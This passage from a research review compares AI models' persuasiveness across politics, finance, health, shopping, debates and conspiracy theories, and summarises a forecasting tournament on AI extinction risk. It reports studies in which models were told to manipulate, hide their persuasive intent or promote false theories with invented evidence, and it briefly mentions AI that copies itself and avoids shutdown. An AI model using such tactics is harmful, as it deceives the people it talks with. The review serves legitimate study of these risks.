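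Neither fifteen data points nor eight are enough to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

The results for one method, telling the model to supply facts about the issue, are stronger evidence. In the first experiment, this method raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for the other instructions, but it was no better at getting signatures. In the second experiment, it was again among the best at changing opinions but came last of the eight methods at getting people to sign, with a gain of 16.2 points. Having people plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and letting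 the model combine every strategy gained 23.7. How much people said they had learned correlated closely with the change in opinions but not at all with the change in signing.

The best-supported method of changing opinions lost its advantage when the same people, in the same conversation, were asked to do something. That makes it hard to be confident that it would keep its advantage with a very different target. The method still worked, though. Sixteen extra signatures per hundred people is a large effect, and nearly any sustained effort by a capable model seems to have worked.

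The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Opinions shifted mainly among those who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Getting a supporter to sign means overcoming inertia rather than disbelief. A skeptical expert asked to approve a form has to be both convinced and moved to act, and has much more at stake than someone giving an email address.

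The same persuader may be best at changing both opinions and actions, even if different methods work best for each. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI outperformed professional canvassers both at changing attitudes and at getting people to donate real money.

### Politics, money, health and shopping

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on three topics. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants discussed a public policy. Others divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements for a complaint such as poor sleep. The model argued for one side and was either explicitly told to use manipulative tactics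 or only given a hidden goal. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments, so the experiments also compare conversation with text.

Conversation did best in finance, less well in policy and worst in health. In finance and policy it beat the cards on three of four outcomes, but not the same three. In finance it got people to stake bonus money on their chosen investments, whereas in policy it got them to back a petition but not to donate part of their bonus. In health, the version with manipulative instructions made more people switch sides. The version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening the views of people who were neutral or already leaned toward its position. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in one subject do not strongly predict results in the others.

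Three subjects is a small sample, and it is unclear how much of the difference between them reflects the model's skill. The health cards, which imitated reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, so they were harder for the model to outperform. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because safety training made it cautious about medical topics. A model equally capable of persuasion in all three subjects could therefore still get these results. Whatever the reason, predicting the health result from the finance test would give the wrong answer.

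Manipulative tactics did not work across all the tasks either. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8 percent when not, but it changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt, among the most common tactics, were associated with less change, although the model may have used them when people were already resisting.

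Akbulut and colleagues mention users' expertise as one reason results might vary between subjects. Their own experiments couldn't show this because the funds and supplements were fictitious, and no participant could have known anything about them beyond what the researchers provided.

Shopping is an easier test for a persuader because most people are willing to consider another book. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a real catalog, after randomly designating a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of readers chose one, hardly more than chance. A chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally did about as well, at 26.8 percent. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade,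 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book. The conversational format therefore added little unless the chatbot was trying to persuade.

When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7 percent of readers chose a sponsored book, so the gain over the search page fell by about half. In Kalla's eight-week political experiment, the covert chatbot had less than a tenth of the effect of an open conversation. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that secrecy explains only part of the weaker effect in Kalla's experiment. Another reason may be that Salvi's readers had come to talk about books, while few of Kalla's participants had probably opened their chatbot to discuss economic policy.

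### Do the same models stay on top?

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether models keep their rank across tasks. In their second experiment, in November 2025, four models argued with 6,157 Americans about raising the minimum wage or letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Each participant heard the case against their own view. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the fact-heavy instruction that had done best in the British experiments. The table gives the effect, in percentage points, on the share of people who took the model's side.

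| Model | Immigration | Minimum wage | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against it | Plain instruction | Fact-heavy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 16.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The models ranked in the same order on both issues. The order was also nearly the same whether they argued for or against a policy, though GPT-5 tied with Claude when arguing against. Some of the gaps are within the margin of error, but on the minimum wage Claude's lead over Grok is about three times its standard error. In an earlier experiment with 12,988 people and mostly older models, Claude also came first and Grok was at or near the bottom. Chen and colleagues infer that a model's ability to persuade carries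 over from one issue to another.

The models' ranking changed with the instruction they were given. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the fact-heavy one. Its predecessor, GPT-4.1, had a similar drop in the earlier experiment, so this is unlikely to be chance. The fact-heavy instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive. The ranking stayed the same when the topic changed from immigration to the minimum wage, but because it changed with the instruction, it is a weak basis for predicting how persuasive the models would be with a toxicologist.

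Claude's lead did not appear in the bookshop experiment, where Salvi and colleagues tested five models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no significant differences between them. But splitting 2,012 people across five models and five versions of the task leaves only about 80 for each combination. With groups that small, a gap of 15 percentage points would barely reach significance, and the largest overall gap between models in the political experiment was about 7 points. The bookshop results are therefore compatible with the same ranking, a different one, or none.

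Chen and colleagues also had a model rate what the chatbots did in 4,790 of the conversations. Opinions changed more when the chatbot suggested concrete actions and less when it challenged or rebutted what the person had said. Citing sources and numbers made no difference. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, and a chatbot presumably rebuts more when it meets more resistance. Still, the pattern gives some reason to doubt that success with the public carries over to experts. A chatbot can do well with most laypeople without winning an argument, but a specialist who has found a mistake in the data will keep objecting until the chatbot addresses it.

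## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Champion debaters and professional canvassers have spent years answering objections, so they are tougher competition for a chatbot than another chatbot would be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that tested AI models against both groups, ordinary people and the winners of a persuasion tournament. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 targets and 18,978 conversations.

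These contests used experts only as persuaders. The targets were adults recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, and paid about £12 an hour. The researchers did not select them for their knowledge of the issues.

### How the contests worked

In the first three experiments, each target rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy. Every position included its main drawback. For example, one position was that the UK should raise the state pension age even if more people with demanding jobs then have to work into their late 60s. Software matched the target with an AI model, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. The two exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes and six turns, and the target rated the position again. Nobody told the targets whether they were talking to a person.

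The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all given the fact-heavy instruction that had worked best in the earlier British experiments. The human persuaders came from four groups. The last two columns show how far each group shifted opinions compared with the control, and how much further AI shifted them.

| Persuaders | How the researchers chose them | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
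|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Representative sample of UK Prolific workers | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | Top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round contest | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at a major international competition | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
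| 19 professional canvassers | Recruited from a UK fundraising firm | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had voted on which positions everyone would argue for. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Both groups and the tournament winners competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged a little over £8 and grew with their effectiveness relative to AI.

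AI's lead over every group was well outside the margin of error. Even against the debaters, the 95 percent confidence interval for its lead ran from 3.1 to 6.1 percentage points. AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

Some of the rules favored the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, so a debater with eight hours of research notes had to retype every fact. Human persuaders also could not type while waiting for a reply. Linch, who accepts that AI won, calls the set-ups "quite contrived". Canvassers could not use their voices or faces in the text format, and everyone was arguing with strangers. The researchers acknowledge that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and an expert's colleagues are such persuaders.

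The fourth experiment measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, tried to get targets to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same task and was instructed to explain concretely what individual donations achieve. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4 pence and the AI raised it by 17.2 pence.

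That makes the AI about 2.7 times as effective, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 12.8 pence. Linch also objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real decisions about giving. This seems fair, since the firm's actual donors to the charity had given about £36 on average. Still, the AI outperformed the canvassers at a task close to their own job, for a cause they knew well.

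### Speed, length and the number of claims

Forty-three of the debaters returned for the second experiment after spending eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the target, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more per message and made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could be chance (the confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5), and AI still led by 4.1 percentage points.

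The researchers also tested the AI with slower, shorter replies. In the first experiment, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When limited to about 51 words and 92 seconds per message, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of fact-checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

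The tie is the paper's most informative result about skill. When the AI could not write more or faster than a person, it did no better or worse with these targets than a well-coached debater.

The test changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered. The limits also made the AI seem more human and less enjoyable to talk to, but they apparently hurt it more as a source of information than as a conversation partner. Targets' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they felt they had learned fell the most, by nearly 12 points each, while ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7 points.

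Claim density accounts for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 kinds of human and AI persuaders (R² = 0.89). The fit is about as good among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone. The researchers plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the number of claims corresponds to the same change in persuasive effect. When they adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, the remaining difference between AI and humans was small and not statistically significant.

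In these results, the kinds of persuader who made more claims were also more persuasive, and AI's lead is about as large as its extra claims would predict. This isn't enough to conclude that adding claims to a conversation makes it more persuasive. There are only thirteen averages, and persuaders who make many claims also write more and probably sound better informed. None of the experiments varied the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same.

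The figures for the coached debaters suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. AI lost 4.2 pp when its claims fell from 37 to 12, or about 2.6 pp for each halving. The debaters' 54 percent increase amounted to 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they made only four or five per conversation after coaching. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed-down AI, with 12, should have beaten them by about 3.6 pp. It tied with them, so the debaters were more persuasive per claim. When the adjusted comparison includes the slowed-down AI, humans also come out 1.4 pp ahead at an equal number of claims, just short of statistical significance.

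An experiment on conspiracy theories came closer to isolating the role of facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a model argue with Americans who believed such a theory, and removed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling the model to be brief halved its word count and cut its claims from 26 to 18 per conversation, without detectably weakening its effect. When told to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the model lowered belief by an average of 3.8 points instead of 10.9.

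The result from Costello and colleagues doesn't rule out an effect of the number of facts. At 2.6 pp per halving, losing a third of the claims would reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points, and they could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points. Their result is therefore compatible with the one from the contests. The instruction that did make the model less persuasive removed its arguments as well as its facts, as they point out, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of facts alone.

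It is still unclear why facts would make chatbots more persuasive. Jillian Fisher, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, suggested in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that people see machines as less fallible than humans. That may be true elsewhere, but it is an unlikely explanation here because machine partners were not labeled as such, and more claims were associated with more persuasion in the human groups too.

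Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less accurate, but inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones in the contests. This fits the earlier finding that making things up did not make a Llama model more persuasive. False claims presumably didn't make the persuaders less effective because a typical target could not identify them during a 14-minute chat.

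### How much human persuaders differ

The researchers estimated a persuasive effect for each of 275 people, with separate estimates for coached debaters before and after coaching. None of the 318 estimates reached the AI's 13.9 percentage points. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

These estimates come from a statistical model that pulls each person's result toward the average, because a few conversations can't measure one person's skill precisely. Suppose the outcomes of single conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points. A debater who held 18 conversations, about the average in the first experiment, would then have a score with a standard error of almost 5 points, which is more than the gap between debaters and random laypeople. The researchers also analyzed the scores without this adjustment. Only three of the 318 people then appeared significantly better than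 AI, when chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as AI.

The true spread in persuasiveness among tournament winners seems to be small. The researchers estimated that a new persuader from the same population would have a 0.09 percent chance of beating AI. If persuaders' effects follow a normal distribution, that puts AI about 3.1 standard deviations above the winners' average. The gap is 6.7 percentage points, so one standard deviation is about 2 points. A persuader better than five out of six winners would therefore shift opinions by roughly 9 points, compared with 7 for an average winner.

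The tournament winners, who had earned their places by persuading other people, shifted a new set of targets by 2.5 percentage points more than random laypeople did. The difference is small, and higher pay, bonuses and practice probably explain part of it. But selection very likely explains some of it too, which suggests that, within this one task, some skill carried over from one set of strangers to the next.

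The debaters faced a bigger change of audience. In competitions they have to win over judges, who are usually experienced debaters themselves and who compare the arguments instead of reporting a change in their own opinions. That is closer to arguing before a specialist than most campaigning is, although the judges are trained in argument and need not know the subject. With the public, world-class debaters did only about 1 pp better than the winners of an amateur tournament. Even that difference could be chance, and the debaters had also had paid research time and a say over the issues. The canvassers, despite years of experience, did no better than the tournament winners, at 6.9 pp compared with 7.2.

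Three groups with very different backgrounds were within 1.4 percentage points of each other. This is some evidence against the view that persuasion is a single large ability that people carry from one audience to another. If such an ability exists, it made little difference in these conversations.

The task may also have left little room for skill to matter. A fundraiser's skill may be looking trustworthy or knowing when to stop talking, and a lobbyist's may be spending two years getting to know an official. Neither is much use in a text chat with a stranger. The small spread also makes it hard to test whether the same people are best with both the public and experts. With outcomes as noisy as in the example above, measuring one person's effect to within a standard error of 1 pp would take 400 conversations with each audience. Finding 400 toxicologists for every persuader would be difficult,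 which may help explain why such tests are so rare.

### Better-informed targets and initial opponents

The researchers checked whether AI's lead depended on any of 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded. Only two clearly made a difference, and both are relevant to skeptical experts.

AI led the human persuaders by 7.0 percentage points among targets who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures measure AI's lead over humans, not its total effect on either group. The 5.4-point lead could mean that AI shifted well-informed targets by 12 points and humans shifted them by 6.6. It could equally mean that AI shifted them by 7 points and humans by 1.6, in which case knowledge would be a strong defense against both.

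AI's smaller lead with better informed targets fits the idea that it wins by supplying information, because those targets have less to learn. But AI kept most of its advantage. Extending the trend to specialists would be guesswork, because the better informed targets were survey participants who knew more than the others about pensions or the monarchy, and a pension actuary knows far more than they did.

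The other characteristic was the target's starting opinion. AI's lead was 8.7 percentage points among targets who began relatively opposed to the position and 3.7 points among those who began relatively favorable, partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Of the targets who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the human group.

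AI converted nearly half of these skeptics, which counts against the idea that it only nudges people who are already sympathetic. But opposition varies in strength. Someone who rates a policy at 45 out of 100 has to move only a few points to cross the middle, and most people have no professional reason to defend their views on returning museum objects. Disagreement alone seems to give people little protection against a fluent persuader, but this doesn't show that experts who disagree are as easy to persuade.

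### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the targets again, typically ten months after the conversation for people in the first two experiments and five months after for those who had talked to canvassers or AI in the third. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, about 15 percent of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, about 5 percent. The researchers also gave targets from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect on how much they donated.

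The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and the difference between 1.9 and 0.4 is small enough to treat with caution. But the fading itself is hard to dispute. It also appeared in the earlier British experiments, where about 40 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month.

Petty and Cacioppo's model predicts that opinions last longer when people change them by thinking through the arguments. The steep decline is therefore weak evidence that many targets were responding to the general impression of a well-informed partner rather than absorbing each of the 37 claims. The evidence is weak because people also hear other things about immigration and pensions in ten months, and may drift back to what their friends think.

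How much the fading matters depends on how soon the decision is made. An argument heard in January has almost no effect on a vote in November, but an engineer who approves a design the same afternoon only has to stay convinced until then. Important approvals often take weeks and involve several people, though, so a specialist has time to reread the argument after the first impression has worn off.

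### High claim density and a target who can check

There are good reasons to think that making 37 claims in 14 minutes might help persuade someone who knows the subject. Specialists are supposed to respond to evidence, and an AI model has read more widely than any of them, so it may know of a study that the specialist has missed. In Wood and colleagues' experiments, strong arguments worked best on the most knowledgeable students. One claim every 23 seconds is also faster than anyone can look things up, so even a specialist would have to judge most of the claims from memory and would be tempted to let some pass. People who know enough to check a claim don't always do so, which is also a problem when physicians receive wrong advice from AI.

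The main counterargument is that making more claims produces more errors, and a specialist who notices errors may discount the other claims too. If each claim has a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a conversation with 12 claims has a 54 percent chance of containing no errors. With 37 claims, the chance falls to 15 percent. The 95 percent assumption is generous, since almost 30 percent of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive combination in the earlier British experiments. At that rate, a conversation with 37 claims would contain about 11 errors.

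Experiments using questions with checkable answers support this worry. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants puzzles about science, logic and probability, and had AI models argue for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently accurate model 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent. When they didn't learn it, they followed the accurate model 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent.

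An expert target resembles the participants who were given the correct answers, because training supplies feedback that a layperson lacks. But those participants learned the truth only after each conversation, while an expert may spot an error during it. Jones and colleagues also found that arguing for the truth was an advantage only when participants had been very confident of their initial answers. Confident people can be wrong, especially on puzzles chosen because people do badly at them, but the result suggests that people need some basis of their own for judging an argument before its accuracy makes much difference to them.

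In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both the persuaders and the people answering quiz questions. Participants went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89 percent of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 46 percent when it argued for a wrong one, compared with 85 and 35 percent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for something false, which is bad news for laypeople. However, participants still resisted the wrong answers more than half the time, and Claude, unlike the human persuaders, became less persuasive as the quiz went on. A specialist in a long exchange might lose patience even sooner.

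There is little direct evidence about expertise. In an exploratory analysis in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Eder et al. (2026) found that people who rated their own expertise higher were less influenced by an AI's recommendation, even though they reported more moral trust in the AI. Eder et al. suggest that domain knowledge gives people grounds for contesting a case tailored to them. Self-rated expertise is a poor measure, but the result is consistent with the smaller lead among better informed targets in the contests.

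Claim density may also keep rising, whether or not it helps with specialists. In the experiment on disclosing persuasive intent described above, a newer model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier British experiments, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. The researchers used the same persuasion instruction and a subset of the same issues. The newer model is the obvious explanation for the increase, but the cause could be something else because the experiment wasn't designed to compare models.

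High claim density probably helps less with an expert than with the public, and could easily do harm. An expert already knows many of the claims and will notice some of the wrong ones. An expert also states their objection, so the persuader doesn't need to cover every possible doubt. A model that made five accurate and relevant claims might well do better with a toxicologist than one that made 37. If volume stops being an advantage, the best guide to how AI compares with skilled humans is the version limited to 51 words at a time, which did about as well as a coached champion debater.

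## Conspiracy believers and professional forecasters: two kinds of skeptic

People who reject a claim may never have seen the best evidence for it, or they may know that evidence well and find it weak. A persuader who relies on supplying facts has much more to offer the first group. AI models have changed conspiracy believers' minds in short conversations. Professional forecasters who doubted that AI would destroy humanity spent eight weeks discussing the arguments with people who feared it might, but barely changed their minds.

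### Conversations with conspiracy believers

According to influential theories, conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and therefore resist counterevidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that the counterevidence in earlier attempts to change these beliefs had been too weak and too general. They asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic.

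The conversations reduced belief by about 20 percent, which would lower a rating of 80 out of 100 to 64. The effect also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and it spread to conspiracy theories the conversation had not covered. It was still there two months later, whereas much of the effect of the political conversations faded within one. This suggests that people had thought the evidence through. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

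In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper after Costello and colleagues reported problems with their data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They released corrected data that September, with 2,094 screened participants instead of 2,190. The main finding still looks solid. The reduction is still about 20 percent and lasts two months, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reports reproducing the results with students in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

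Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also work on people who think they are talking to a human, so trust in machines doesn't seem to be the explanation. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports new work by much the same research group in which chatbots countered theories that were still emerging, which means the method doesn't depend on debunkers having had time to prepare.

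### The same method used to promote conspiracies

If people respond to evidence, a persuader should do better when the evidence supports its position. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence in all but the third experiment. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

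The table shows how far belief in the theory moved on the 100-point scale.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
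| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

These are before-and-after changes with no control group, which is probably acceptable here because people in earlier experiments of this kind hardly changed their ratings after an unrelated chat.

On average, the models promoted false theories about as well as they debunked them. In the first experiment, participants rated the promoting version as less adversarial, with stronger arguments and more new information. But debunking more often produced the large changes of mind needed to persuade a single expert. In the same experiment, it moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7 percent that far.

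Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds, but left its debunking about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often arguing against it instead as it laid out accurate facts. Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 percent of the standard model's. The remaining effect came from using true statements selectively, such as by emphasizing a suspicious detail and leaving out the context that explains it. Because such arguments may contain no false statements, a specialist would be more likely to notice the missing context than to catch a falsehood.

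Without such an instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved much like the restricted model. When told to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three recent models mostly complied.

Correction undid the new beliefs. After hearing the case for a theory, participants learned that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. Arguments that fail when checked are poorly suited to persuading people who check claims for a living.

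More-educated participants moved only slightly less than others, which fits Wood's finding that knowledge of another subject does not make people much harder to persuade. People who trusted AI moved more, and frequent users of AI moved less. Costello and colleagues did not measure what participants knew about their own theory, so the results don't show how a structural engineer would respond to a chatbot arguing that explosives brought down the World Trade Center. They also don't show whether AI can persuade firm disbelievers, since everyone began undecided. The closest evidence comes from the contests with debaters, where AI won over about half of the people who initially opposed a policy.

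### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The claim the forecasters considered, that AI might cause human extinction by 2100, was much more credible than most conspiracy theories. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held a four-month tournament on this and other threats to humanity. According to its report, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had a proven record of accurate predictions about the near future, and 89 experts in fields related to the risks.

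The tournament rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. Hadshar explains, in an account written with the institute, that participants moved through four stages of deliberation and had incentives to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, so for such questions the organizers used reciprocal scoring. This method rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast, which gives them a reason to understand the other side but not to agree with it.

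The two groups remained far apart after four months of working together, and neither persuaded the other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12 and 2.13 percent.

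Critics suggested that the arguments had never had a fair hearing. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, possibly including some of the AI experts, had not really encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction before. Another participant complained of seeing nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and admitted being unprepared to explain why AI was "underhyped". A third noticed that discussion within the teams tailed off. If these critics were right, the superforecasters, like the conspiracy believers, had yet to hear a good case for the other side.

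### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

The institute tested that possibility in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were skeptical of the danger and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters from the tournament, and the other two were subject specialists. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

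The researchers first asked the skeptics to read a series of essays on AI risk. Pairs from opposing groups then met by video every two weeks, usually with a moderator, and had to summarize each other's views. Most skeptics also attended question sessions with specialists from organizations including DeepMind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

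| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Existential catastrophe included both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The skeptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Five raised their forecasts because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs.

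Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the skeptics may not have caused even this change. Three of the six attributed it to governments and the public, who had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited an argument about past evidence, which concerned how often other species had died out after humans arose.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible causes of the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the first, poor engagement or misunderstanding, because each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. They acknowledge that a person can summarize an argument without appreciating its strength, but the skeptics had certainly heard the other side's arguments.

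The second possible cause was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and staff proposed about 250 events that might change people's minds, then made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find an AI capable of copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the participants' estimates, learning the answer would shrink a typical 22.7-point disagreement by only about 1.2 points on average.

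Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimates were 40 percent among the worried and 30 percent among the skeptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing and about whether an AI disaster would kill everybody.

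The last cause was a difference in general outlook. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to many large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Skeptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, though they expected to change their minds if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in a real system. This is a problem for even a good persuader who has only arguments to offer.

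Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, so neither group has become the obvious authority. Both underestimated AI on one prominent question. The experts had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that level in 2025. The project itself appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

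### How different were the two results?

Part of the difference between a 16-point fall for a conspiracy believer and a 0.02-point rise for a skeptical forecaster comes from measuring change in points. People who start at 0.1 percent can double their estimate and still move by only a tenth of a point.

Bayes' rule gives a fairer comparison. It describes how evidence should change a belief, and it works with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

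odds after = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. When a believer falls from 80 to 64 percent, the odds fall from 4 to about 1.8, a factor of 2.25. The next table applies evidence of that strength to each person. It treats the believer's rating as a probability, which is only roughly right.

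| Person | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy believer, hearing evidence against the theory | 80% | 64% | −16 points |
| Person worried about AI, hearing evidence of less risk | 25% | 13% | −12 points |
| AI skeptic, hearing evidence of more risk | 0.10% | 0.22% | +0.12 points |

The worried group's median actually fell to 20 percent, which cut the odds by a factor of 1.33, and the skeptics' median rose to 0.12 percent, which raised the odds by a factor of 1.2. Both groups moved less than the conspiracy believer despite having far more time, but the difference is much smaller when measured in odds than in percentage points.

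For most practical purposes, the percentage points still matter. Moving a skeptic from 0.1 to 20 percent would take evidence with a strength of about 250. Someone who needs that skeptic to support an expensive precaution has to find such evidence, because doubling the skeptic's estimate to 0.2 percent may achieve nothing.

### Three explanations

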